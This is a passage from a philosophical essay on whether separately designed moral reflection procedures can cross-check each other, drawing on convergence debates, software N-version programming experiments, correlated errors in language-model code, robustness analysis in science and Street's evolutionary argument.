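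The essay lists choices that information and logic leave open, which it calls free parameters. Some are in ethics itself. For example, two people who both think only pleasure matters may still disagree about which experiences are best. Others are in the procedure, such as how much weight to give intuitions relative to simple principles, or how far to let people move from their original values. A and C could disagree because their teams set these parameters differently, as with the weights in the trolley simulations.

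Beisbart and Brun don't regard different results as a defect of reflective equilibrium. The simulations explored differences in starting commitments, weights and luck, but people may also have different background theories, or too little time to try every order of dealing with conflicts. Beisbart and Brun argue that every theory of justification has to allow for such differences.

Subjectivists can still sometimes infer from disagreement that a procedure is faulty, because indeterminacy may affect only some questions. The word "bald" has no exact boundary, but some people are clearly bald. Carlsmith thinks a person's possible idealized selves may similarly disagree about many things but almost all refuse to spend their lives eating as many bricks as possible. Suppose a person has 100 equally acceptable procedures, of which 99 reject the brick-eating life and 55 reject creating the trillion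 people. Two different procedures picked at random will disagree about the bricks 2% of the time and about the trillion people 50% of the time. Disagreement about the bricks is therefore good evidence that one of the procedures isn't acceptable, but disagreement about the trillion people is very weak evidence of this.

Running the procedures for longer might not make them agree. Carlsmith finds any particular stopping point arbitrary. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, why not a hundred copies for a billion years? The choice would not matter if, beyond some point, more copies and more time never changed a procedure's answer. But different procedures could still settle on different answers. B might always return yes and C always no, however long B's copies deliberate or C's delegates bargain.

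People can also make mistakes by their own standards, even if no procedure is privileged. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants a puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that can't feel anything. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about the robot's happiness. If a procedure gives Alfred false information that leaves him devoted to the robot, we can say it has failed him without saying which of many better-informed Alfreds is the ideal one.

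### Gloor's objection to betting on convergence

Uncertainty about this might seem to favour deferring to reflection procedures. If the procedures converge, people who stick to their present convictions could miss the answer reflection would have led them to. If the procedures don't converge, every outcome is equally good, so people lose nothing by deferring.

Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on moral anti-realism, objects that the second step is true only for people whose values are still largely unformed. Convergence is attractive because it would give a person principles they would feel drawn to after their best reflection. Some people already feel drawn to their convictions in this way. If they defer and the procedures don't converge, they give up something they care about for a fairly arbitrary result.

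Suppose someone firmly believes it would be wrong to create the trillion people, and thinks there is a 30% chance that procedures converge. By this person's present standards, deferring would gain 10 units of value if procedures converge and lose 5 if they don't. The expected value of deferring is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, so the person should not defer. Someone with no firm view would lose nothing if procedures didn't converge, so deferring would have an expected gain of 3.

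Carlsmith agreed that greater confidence in one's values plausibly supports choosing a more conservative procedure, one unlikely to change those values drastically. But he added that very uncertain people might want one too, and that caution may be reasonable for nearly everyone. An open-ended procedure can lead an uncertain person to values they would now dread.

Gloor's objection is limited because confidence doesn't reliably show that a conviction deserves protection. Carlsmith's reader, who became an egoist because of a novel, is confident too. Gloor allows for this by excluding people who are making easily identifiable mistakes, but someone still has to identify them. A person can use a cross-check to look for these mistakes without promising to accept whatever results the procedures produce.

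### Forecasts of convergence

How far reflective people would agree is partly an empirical question and is separate from whether realism is true. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* describes how a realist and an anti-realist could both expect all humans to reach the same ideals and disagree only about whether those ideals were really true. Another such pair could both expect lasting disagreement, with the realist insisting that one side was right.

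Opinion on the empirical question is divided. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) conclude that widespread convergence on the correct moral view is unlikely. But MacAskill was surprised by how many people disagreed in conversation. Some, including people with quite anti-realist views, thought that even a world under a single ruler would have a good chance of turning out nearly as well as possible.

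MacAskill and Moorhouse think that people's present agreement is weak evidence that they would agree after more reflection. Nearly everyone values health and wealth because these help with almost any goal. Once people can pursue their ultimate goals directly, someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences may want very different worlds. People have also reflected very little so far, and their views could move further apart as they reflect more, just as two people who start at the same place will still be close together after each walks 10 metres but could be far apart after 100 miles.

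Forethought models this as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time, so four times as much reflection doubles the distance. A reader objected that the model's two dimensions were arbitrary. Moorhouse agreed and added that views would move apart faster with more dimensions.

A more important assumption is that nothing pulls the views together. Suppose two people start with the same view, represented as a number, and each person's view then changes in random steps with a typical size of 1. The typical gap between them is about 14 after 100 steps and about 141 after 10,000. If each step also moves the view a tenth of the way toward some common point, such as a moral truth or a shared human preference, the typical gap is about 3 after either number of steps. The random walk shows what would happen without such a pull, but it isn't evidence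 that there is none.

Readers of the summary suggested possible sources of a pull. One proposed that richer and happier people have more time and energy to think about ethics, and that the few who actively look for moral truth could slowly influence everyone else. Moorhouse replied that ethics competes with other uses of leisure, even among the very rich, and that the most persuasive moral views may not be the best ones. Other commenters expected that, after reflection, they would want people similar to them to get what they want. Forethought compares this to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be their best friend forever, since both people could change enormously.

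The essay also questions the common intermediate position that humans would agree with each other but not with aliens or artificial minds. It argues that shared human preferences are too weak to bring people to exactly the same view. Anything strong enough to do so, such as arguments that persuade almost any thinker, would probably work on other minds too. Forethought therefore considers very broad convergence and almost no convergence each more likely than convergence among humans alone.

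One participant in *Dialogue*, a debate about whether there is a natural concept of good, thinks that neither humans nor language models have discovered such a concept yet, and that our morals fail badly outside familiar situations. If that is right, we should expect more disagreement between reflection procedures on a question about a trillion people than on one about keeping a promise to a friend.

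However, Forethought's pessimism is about agreement on nearly everything that makes a future as good as possible, so it doesn't directly apply to a cross-check in which A, B and C are used to answer a yes-or-no question. Two people who think only total pleasure matters might disagree about which pleasures to fill the universe with, but both would say yes to the trillion barely happy lives.

### What a believer and a sceptic should conclude

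Belief in convergence affects how strongly C's "no" suggests a fault. In the earlier example, 30% of pairs of procedures contained a fault, and faulty pairs diverged 80% of the time. Suppose that sound pairs diverge 10% of the time if reflection converges on questions like this one and 70% of the time if it doesn't. Someone who is unsure whether it converges should change their mind about two things when they see a divergence:

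| Belief in convergence beforehand | Probability of a fault after divergence | Belief in convergence after divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 68% | 79% |
| 50% | 46% | 30% |
| 10% | 35% | 5% |

The believer in the first row should mostly suspect a fault. The sceptic in the last row expected the divergence, so it should hardly increase their suspicion of a fault. Both can respond reasonably to the same result and still disagree about what it means.

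Repeated divergence should bring them closer together. Suppose five cross-checks on similar questions, each with a different pair of procedures, all end in divergence. If faults in one pair don't affect the others, the believer's confidence in convergence should fall from 90% to about 11%. The probability that any particular pair has a fault should then be about 38%, compared with 68% after a single divergence, so there is less reason to blame a fault for any one disagreement when disagreement is widespread.

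This calculation assumes that both people know how common faults are. A committed realist could reject the figure of 30% and conclude from the five divergences that most reflection procedures are badly designed. The rate of divergence alone can't show whether the realist is right, because it would be high if faults were widespread, but also if procedures without faults failed to converge.

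## Why separately built versions fail together: experiments and models from software

A cross-check misses more errors the more often separate teams go wrong on the same questions. Software engineers have measured how often this happens with programs, whose outputs they could check.

### Voting and comparison testing

In N-version programming, N separately written versions of a program run on each input, and the system uses the output that most of them give. Liming Chen and Avizienis proposed this in 1978 to protect against faults that survive testing. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

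Comparison testing uses separate versions to find faults before anyone relies on the program. Testers run two versions on the same inputs and investigate every disagreement. They don't have to work out the right output for each input, so they can run far more tests. But when both versions give the same wrong output, the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, calculated how much this weakness can slow testing. Suppose a fault makes one version fail on one input in a million, and the other version gives the same wrong output on a share r of those inputs. Testers who knew the right outputs would need a million tests on average to find the fault. Testers who could only compare the versions would need up to 1/(1 − r) times as many, which is up to twice as many if r is 50% and up to ten times as many if r is 90%, and they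 would never find the fault if r is 100%.

The search is shorter if the other version's fault also causes failures of its own, because once testers find and repair that fault, it no longer hides the first one. If the two faults are equally common and r is 90%, the testers need 5.5 times as many tests rather than ten times as many. In the programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment, faults usually overlapped only partly in this way, and pairs that always failed identically were very rare.

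Comparison can therefore find most shared faults if it is easy to run many tests, but reflection procedures might answer only 200 questions. A fault that affects 2% of questions would affect about four of them. If A and B give the same wrong answer to 90% of the affected questions, they have a 66% chance of agreeing on all four, which would leave the fault hidden.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

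Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote nine programs at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. All 27 students used the same specification, which the researchers had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that programs shared.

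The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs, which they estimated equaled about 20 years of use. They checked the outputs against those of a 28th, "gold" program, which had been through several million tests in the earlier experiment.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst was right on 99.03%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. At least three failed on 704 of these, and eight failed on two of them.

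If the programs fail independently, their individual failure rates give the probability that none of them fails on an input and the probability that exactly one does. The remaining probability is that of a joint failure, in which two or more fail. Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* puts the number of joint failures expected by chance at 127, about a tenth of what Knight and Leveson observed. Their test statistic, the gap in standard deviations, was 100.51, and anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

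Being taught together doesn't explain the result, since all the common faults the researchers had found by then involved programs from both universities. Inexperience doesn't fully explain it either. The student with the most real-time programming experience, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with other programs.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. One shared fault was in a test for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 times because of this. Another failed 37 times, and the first program also failed each of those times.

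Four students made a different mistake by comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This works in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers with limited precision. The cosines of 0 and 1 degrees are 1 and 0.99985, which are the same to three decimal places. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made programs fail together on only eight inputs.

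Two programs can therefore share a mistake and still fail mostly on different inputs. Knight and Leveson later found that two programs could also fail on the same input because of different faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs. Finding no common flaw in the specifications of A and B would therefore not show that the procedures go wrong on different questions.

### The dispute over the experiment

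Avizienis and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that the experiment had tested careless programming instead of N-version programming. They objected that the researchers had not imposed a development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification gave the programs little room to differ.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their programs before submitting them. The programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an experiment by Kelly. This comparison is weak because, as Knight and Leveson acknowledge, Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs. They argued more convincingly that their specification was short because it left the choice of algorithms to the students, while the 64-page specification in a study by Avizienis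 and colleagues prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures.

The critics also presented that study as evidence against Knight and Leveson's result. Its six programs had 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. But this doesn't show that the programs failed independently, since different faults can still make programs fail together. The study also looked for faults partly by comparing the programs with each other, which would miss any fault that all six shared.

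Knight and Leveson counted a group of programs as failing if most of its members failed, even if they failed in different ways. Joseph objected to this definition, arguing that the group gives a wrong output only if its members make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority has also failed, because it doesn't produce the output it should.

Joseph's distinction matters more for a cross-check, which only needs to reveal that something is wrong. Each program in the experiment produced 241 results per input, so two programs that both failed could still disagree. The 1,255 joint failures may therefore include some that a comparison would have caught. However, the outcome did not change when the researchers repeated the vote separately for each result, which suggests that programs that failed together usually shared at least one wrong result. For yes-or-no verdicts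 the distinction disappears, because two wrong answers always match.

The strongest evidence against the critics came from a later experiment led by David Eckhardt of NASA. Kelly and other researchers at four universities produced 20 programs using a method similar to the one in Avizienis's study. These programs didn't fail independently either.

Voting still lowered the average failure rate in both experiments. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the rate fell from 0.07% for single programs to 0.004% for groups of three, and in the NASA experiment it fell from 0.6% to 0.02%. But some groups of three in Knight and Leveson's experiment were less reliable than some single programs.

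### Why hard inputs cause joint failures

Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985, which Littlewood, Popov and Strigini describe in detail in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001). The explanation starts with all the programs that a team might write for a task, some more likely than others. Let t(x), the difficulty of input x, be the probability that a program chosen at random from these fails on x.

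If two teams work separately, the probability that both of their programs fail on x is t(x)². Over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is the mean of t², which can be written as

P(both fail) = (mean of t)² + variance of t

The first term is the rate of joint failure that independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise it is positive, as in the earlier example of easy and hard questions, and the programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

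Suppose t is 0.5 for 10% of inputs and 0.01 for the rest. The mean is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 5.9%, so if two versions failed independently, both would fail on 0.059², or about 0.35%, of inputs. The true rate is 0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.01², or about 2.5%, roughly seven times as high.

A majority vote of three such programs would hardly help. It would be wrong on half of the hard inputs, just like a single program, and on almost none of the easy ones. Its overall failure rate would be 5.0%, compared with 5.9% for one program. If the programs failed independently, the vote's failure rate would be 1.0%.

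When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the task had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar, which gives this explanation some direct support. The population question could be hard in the same way for reflection procedures, since it involves numbers far outside anyone's experience and a simple principle that conflicts with a strong intuition. Three teams could all get it wrong even if they shared no interview, simulation or teacher.

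### Making different things hard

Difficulty also depends on how a team works. Someone who solves a geometry problem with algebra may struggle with different cases from someone who draws it. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different development methods. If t₁ and t₂ measure how difficult each input is under two methods, then

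P(both fail) = (mean of t₁) × (mean of t₂) + covariance of t₁ and t₂

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to find the same inputs hard and negative if one tends to find hard what the other finds easy. Suppose each method again finds 10% of inputs hard, with the same failure rates as before. The result depends on how many of those inputs are the same:

| Share of the first method's hard inputs that are also hard for the second | Inputs on which both programs fail |
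|---|---|
| All | 2.5% |
| Half | 1.3% |
| A tenth | 0.35%, as independence predicts |
| None | 0.11% |

Halving the overlap between the inputs that are hard for each method nearly halves the rate of joint failure. But that rate is as low as it would be if the methods failed independently only when there is almost no overlap.

A different method can also be too unreliable to help. If the second method fails on half of all inputs, easy and hard alike, then both programs fail together on 2.95% of inputs, which is worse than the 2.5% for two programs written with the first method. Littlewood and colleagues also note that three programs written with different methods can produce a worse majority vote than three written with one method, even if all the methods are equally reliable.

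There is little evidence that developers can achieve a negative covariance. Littlewood and Miller found a positive covariance in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment. They found a negative covariance in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case contrived.

The best evidence comes from people looking for faults rather than writing programs. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) analysed an experiment with two railway signalling programs, each containing eight planted faults. In the experiment, 27 students checked the programs' code and 36 others tested the programs by running them. In the second program, 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers missed another.

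On average, checkers missed 44% of the faults in that program and testers missed 49%. If their misses were independent, a checker and a tester would both miss 21.7% of the faults. Using the results for each fault, the researchers calculated that they would both miss 17.9%, compared with 25.3% for two checkers. But in the first program, a checker and a tester would both miss 19.9%, slightly more than the 19.4% that independence predicts. Both results depend on only eight faults, but they show that the same two methods can complement each other on one task and not on another.

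The closest parallel for reflection procedures might be to pair one that examines general principles with one that works through individual cases. B's copies and C's delegates both spend most of their time arguing, so they may differ less in this respect than their specifications suggest.

### Programs written by language models

Language models make it easy to develop versions separately. A researcher can start three sessions that exchange no messages, which is stricter isolation than most human teams achieve. But if all three sessions use the same language model, they have the same training, and Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts that they will tend to fail on the same inputs.

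In Ron and colleagues' repetition of Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 of the 48 programs written by AI agents never failed in a million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. In 146 pairs of programs written in different programming languages, both programs failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

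The main shared fault was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles are often the same, but the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The shortcut is easy to trust, as is a moral principle that gives the right answer in familiar cases.

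Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 per program to 131 per group of three. However, one program caused 10,469 failures, more than half of the total, and any two sound programs could outvote it. Voting was much less effective against the shared fault. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, the same as the number of times programs failed together within each of the three languages.

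In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of tasks. They had 12 models write programs for 224 problems in five languages, using three kinds of prompt. A majority vote of five programs raised the share that passed every test from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently.

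The choice of model mattered most. Groups of five programs from a single model achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. Changing the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, made little difference. The most complementary pair of models achieved 69%, but no combination was more reliable than the best single model.

The researchers also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault, which was using totals such as the dimensions of a grid when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Reflection procedures that disagree about which questions to answer yes may likewise be making the same mistake in different ways.

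It is unclear whether better models will make more varied mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had less in common with other models in the tests they failed. Kim and colleagues found the opposite on multiple-choice questions, where more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, even if they came from different companies. The two studies measured different things. In programming, stronger models may avoid the simple errors that weaker ones share, while on multiple-choice tests they may miss only the questions with a very tempting wrong answer. Nogueira and colleagues also didn't test the largest models available, so their figures may not apply to the strongest current ones.

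Models from different companies can make the same errors. In one comparison, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions. The researchers rated some of the pairs themselves and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human one as the model's error. These errors were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. But part of this correlation could come from the human ratings. If a person rates a CV too harshly, every model that rates it fairly appears to make the same error. Judging reflection procedures against one philosopher's verdicts would have the same problem.

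These findings matter if language models write or run reflection procedures. Suppose three sessions of one model write the specifications of A, B and C, and the same model plays the person, the hundred copies and the delegates. Asking one session to think like a utilitarian and another to be creative would probably do little to make their errors differ. Using different models should help more, but Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest the models would still share many errors.

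A language model would also be a poor judge of which procedure had gone wrong. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades were too high for models less accurate than the judge, because a wrong answer was marked correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. If A and the judge made the same mistake about the population question, the judge would mark C as wrong.

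### Where the analogy breaks down

Knight and Leveson could count joint failures because they had a gold program to check the other 27 against. They accepted that all 28 programs might share an undetected fault, which would only have strengthened their conclusion. The programs' mistakes were common enough to disprove independence but too rare to make a majority vote of all 27 differ from the gold program on any input, since no more than eight ever failed at once. We have no reason to assume that mistakes about unfamiliar moral questions are as rare.

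Without a gold program, the hardest questions can look like the easiest. If separately written procedures get a yes-or-no question wrong with probability t, two of them disagree about it with probability 2t(1 − t). That is 50% when t is 0.5, but about 2% when t is 0.01 or 0.99. Comparing the procedures' answers therefore tends to miss questions that nearly all of them get wrong.

The programs also had a specification that defined correct output. A student who forgot that an angle of 180 degrees makes a straight line was wrong by the rules of geometry, whatever the other 26 programs did. The specifications of A, B and C describe how to reach a verdict but don't define which verdict is correct. If the person's values don't settle the question of the trillion lives, t is undefined for that question, because no verdict would count as a failure.

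## When agreement between procedures is evidence

Suppose C had also returned yes, so that all three procedures favoured creating the trillion barely happy people. Their agreement would be reassuring only if faulty procedures would probably have disagreed, and the software experiments give reason to doubt that they would. Scientists face a similar problem when several simplified models give the same result and nobody can check it directly. Philosophers of science use the term "robustness analysis" for trusting a result more when different methods lead to it.

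### Independent lies

A biologist who simplifies an ecosystem to model it can't easily tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) recommended building several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on the details of any one model.

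Levins applied this to the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. One model had a few distinct environments and another had a continuous range. Both supported the claim, but they left out genetics and identified only the population best suited to its surroundings. Levins therefore added a model of a single gene with two variants, which also supported the claim as long as the environment varied enough.

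Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2005) discusses another such result, which concerns pesticides that kill both predators and their prey. In a simple model, the average number of predators is r/a and the average number of prey is m/(ab), where r is the prey's growth rate, m is the predators' death rate, a is how easily predators catch prey, and b is how well they turn prey into offspring. A pesticide lowers r and raises m, so it leaves fewer predators and, surprisingly, more prey. Prey still gain relative to predators if the model also limits the prey population or how much a predator can eat. By contrast, the simple model's endless regular cycles disappear when the prey population has a limit.

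Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement guarantees a true result only if we know that at least one of the models is true. This is a serious objection because scientists use robustness analysis precisely when all their models are simplified, and therefore strictly false. Orzack and Sober also questioned the word "independent". Levins's models share an assumption by design, so if one gives a result, the others are more likely to give it too. Models can also contradict each other, as when one assumes that animals mate at random and another that they prefer similar mates. Orzack and Sober concluded that robustness "lacks proper definition" (quoted in Bycroft 2010, *Going Outside the Model*).

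*A Response to Orzack and Sober* (Levins 1993) divides each model into a core C, which all the models share, and a part V that varies. If C and V₁ together imply a result, and C and V₂ together imply the same result, then C implies it whenever V₁ or V₂ is true. If the varied parts cover every possibility, C implies the result by itself. Agreement therefore helps to show what follows from the core, but evidence that the core is true has to come from observation.

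Agreement among A, B and C therefore supports the conditional claim that the answer is yes if the interviews captured the person's values, welfare fits on a single scale, and the person's present views are the right place to start. The agreement doesn't support any of these assumptions.

Three procedures give little support even to the conditional claim. Suppose the teams could choose from four ways to settle conflicts, three stopping rules and five ways to improve the person. That would allow 60 specifications, and A, B and C would be 5% of them. *Idealizations and Partitions* (2021) defends robustness analysis for cases in which the models' simplifications together cover the space of possibilities, but nobody has a list of all the possible reflection procedures against which to check A, B and C.

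### Agreement from a shared assumption

Levins also described two models that agreed because they shared an unintended assumption. In both, species with a higher growth rate had smaller average populations, because the growth rate also controlled how fast a population crashed when it grew too large. Adding predators from outside the model can reverse the result. Suppose an area can support 1,000 animals and predators remove 10% of the population each year. In the standard growth equation, the population then settles at 1,000 × (1 − 0.1/r), which is 500 if r is 0.2 and 800 if r is 0.5.

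Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen credit the philosopher William Wimsatt with identifying the main questions that philosophers still ask about robustness, including when it counts as evidence. In 1981, Wimsatt described a case that misled more people. It concerns group selection, in which a trait spreads because groups that have it outlast or outgrow other groups, even if the trait harms the individuals who carry it. Biologists built many mathematical models of this process in the 1960s and 1970s, and most concluded that it was possible but too weak to matter much.

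In *A Critical Review of the Models of Group Selection* (1978), the biologist Michael Wade found that the models shared several assumptions that made group selection weak. One was that migrants from all the groups mix in a common pool before forming new groups. Suppose half the groups are 80% altruists and the other half are 20% altruists. If the migrants mix, the pool is 50% altruists, and the share in a new group of ten founders typically differs from that average by about 16 percentage points. If each new group's founders all come from one old group, the typical difference is about 33 points. Group selection depends on differences between groups, so mixing the migrants makes it much weaker.

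Wade found large effects of group selection in laboratory populations of flour beetles, which gave biologists a reason to question the many models that predicted small ones. Without his experiments, the models' agreement would have looked like strong evidence. A dozen reflection procedures that all start from one set of interviews could mislead in the same way, and there is no experiment to check them against.

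### Ruling out rival explanations

Wimsatt explains why robustness works by assuming that methods fail independently, which would make it unlikely that several of them all mislead us. The philosopher Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that some of the best examples of robustness in science don't meet this condition.

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He wondered whether the motion was peculiar to that pollen, but pollen from other plants jiggled too. So did powdered minerals, which ruled out a vital force in living matter as the cause. Einstein explained in 1905 that moving molecules in the liquid were pushing the grains, and the physicist Jean Perrin later cited the whole series of experiments as evidence for this.

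These experiments were far from independent, because the pollen and the powder were both in water. If something about the water made one experiment misleading, the other was probably misleading too. The powder was still important evidence, because it would have stayed still if a vital force had caused the movement.

Schupbach generalises from this. Suppose a hypothesis H and a rival explanation both explain why several methods have given the same result. Another method can support H if H strongly predicts that the method will give the same result and the rival strongly predicts that it won't. The method can otherwise be almost identical to the earlier ones. In this respect Schupbach's account differs from the covariance model of software failures, which depends on how often two methods fail together across all inputs.

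Schupbach also shows how much support the new result gives. Suppose that after seeing the pollen move, a scientist thinks there is a 40% chance that molecules are responsible, a 50% chance that a vital force is, and a 10% chance of some other cause that would also move the powder. When the powder moves, the vital force is ruled out. The probability of the molecular explanation rises to 40/50, or 80%, and that of the other causes rises to 20%. If the vital force had started with a probability of only 2%, ruling it out would have raised the molecular explanation from 40% to just 41%. A new method can therefore add more support when it tests an explanation that someone has good reason to believe.

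### Objections to Schupbach's account

In Brownian motion, molecules push the grains and make them jiggle. *The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris 2021) compares this kind of evidence to readings from bathroom scales. If several scales from different makers all show 300 pounds, the best explanation is that the person weighs 300 pounds, because their weight presses on every scale. Mathematical models have no such link to their subject. The predators and prey in the sea don't affect the equations that describe them, so the truth of a result can't by itself explain why several models agree on it.

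The person's values affect the interviews, which affect the output of every reflection procedure. If the person had cared less about numbers, A, B and C might all have returned no. Agreement between the procedures can therefore be evidence about what the person values, much as agreement between scales is evidence about weight. But many realists think that moral truths don't cause anything, so they need another explanation of why procedures would agree on the truth.

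Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that Schupbach's account also fails for models that make incompatible assumptions about the same thing, such as how clouds form. If the difference between the assumptions matters, at most one model can be right for good reasons, so the accuracy of both can't explain their agreement. If the difference doesn't matter, the models were bound to agree, so their agreement rules nothing out. Harris concludes that someone who doesn't know whether the difference matters can't use Schupbach's account either.

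That conclusion seems too strong. Someone who is unsure can take seriously that the models may be accurate and the difference may not matter, and also that the result may depend on how one model treats clouds. If a model that treats clouds differently gives the same result, the second possibility becomes less likely, so being unsure whether a difference matters is a good reason to test it.

Harris argues more convincingly that agreement can be evidence even if nothing explains it. Suppose exactly one of ten people in a room saw a murder, the other nine will guess at random, and there are five equally likely suspects. If the first person names suspect 1, the probability that suspect 1 is guilty rises from 20% to 28%. It reaches 60% if the first five people all name suspect 1, and 92% if the first nine do. The more people we ask, the more likely it is that we have asked the witness.

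A subjectivist who thinks that one reflection procedure is privileged could reason in the same way. At most one of A, B and C can be the privileged procedure, and their agreement is strong evidence only if one of them probably is. This is hard to judge without knowing what the other possible procedures are.

Harris also describes Ryan O'Loughlin's objection that climate models differ in so many ways at once that comparing them can't isolate one rival explanation. A, B and C have this problem too. If C disagreed with A, the cause could be the bargaining, the stopping rule or the way the person's credences became seats. Changing one feature of A and running it again would be a better way to test one explanation.

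### What reflection procedures are likely to share

When reflection procedures agree, something they share might explain the agreement. On Schupbach's account, we should ask, for each shared feature, whether some available procedure would give a different answer if that feature were the reason they agree.

**The designers' culture.** Three teams at similar universities may all assume that a person's considered opinion settles what is valuable for them. A team from a tradition that gives more authority to family or religious teachers might write a different brief. Such teams exist, so this is one of the easier assumptions to test. But recruiting widely can't expose a mistake that every available culture makes. Athens, Rome and Han China all had slaves, and three teams of their scholars might have agreed that slavery was acceptable.

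A, B and C all favor tidy theories. A looks for principles that cover many judgments. B's copies argue for a thousand years, and a principle that fits in one sentence is easier to remember and defend than a hundred exceptions. C gives seats only to ethical theories, so a person's untidy collection of judgments is not represented. We can write a procedure without this preference and see what it returns.

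Procedures can agree because they omit the same beings. The population question mentions only people. Suppose that feeding each person requires 20 farmed fish at any one time, each with a welfare of −0.1. The trillion people would need 20 trillion fish, whose total welfare would be −2,000 billion, so the overall total would fall from 1,000 billion to −1,000 billion. For the ten billion people, it would fall only from 800 billion to 780 billion. Even someone who thinks only total welfare matters would then reject the population of a trillion. A procedure with delegates for animals would expose this omission, but we can't design a similar test for a kind of being that nobody has thought of.

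All the procedures answer the same list of questions, so comparing their answers can't show that the list omits an important one. Each procedure could also propose questions. For example, B's copies could list what they would need to know before voting. This would catch a question that only some procedures overlook.

**Evolved intuitions.** Every available procedure must start from human judgments, which natural selection helped to shape.

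### Street's evolutionary argument

The philosopher Sharon Street explains why this might matter in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Most people think they have more reason to help their own children than to help strangers. The obvious evolutionary explanation is that parents who cared for their children left more descendants. Street argues that selection influenced our values so much that realists must explain how this influence relates to the moral truth.

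If natural selection shaped our values independently of the moral truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had ended up close to it. Realists could say instead that selection favoured ancestors who recognised moral truths. But this is a scientific claim, and Street thinks there is a better explanation. Caring for children helps them survive whether or not parents ought to do it, so the moral truth adds nothing to the explanation.

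Reflection seems unable to solve the problem. We evaluate some moral judgments by relying on others, and natural selection influenced those too. So if evolution distorted the person's starting judgments, A, B and C could all agree on a distorted answer.

To test this, we would want a procedure that starts with the values of beings with a different evolutionary history. Street imagines how different our values might be if we had evolved more like lions or social insects. Even if we could interview intelligent insects and run A on their answers, the result would be hard to interpret. If they disagreed with us about the trillion people, we wouldn't know whose values were distorted. If they agreed, it might be because selection makes almost any species favour large numbers of descendants.

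In one case from psychology, robustness confirms that a mistake is widespread. After reading about a woman who cares about social justice, many people judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Schupbach notes that psychologists found this kind of error in a variety of experiments and took its robustness as evidence that it is a real feature of human thinking. Agreement between A, B and C could similarly show that an intuition is deeply rooted without showing that it is correct.

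David Enoch, the critic of idealization discussed earlier, gave a realist reply in 2010. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. If so, selection gave our ancestors roughly correct values by favouring those who valued things that helped them survive, even though the truth of those values played no part in the process. That would explain the coincidence. Street objects that such replies assume a moral claim, that survival is good, when our ability to recognise moral truths is in doubt. Enoch could answer that we can't defend eyesight without relying on what people have seen, and few of us stop trusting eyesight for that reason.

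Enoch's reply may save some of our moral knowledge, but it doesn't help much with the population question. Our ancestors never had to choose between a trillion barely happy people and ten billion very happy ones. We can't infer from the goodness of survival which choice is right, and it gives us little reason to think that selection prepared us to recognize the right one.

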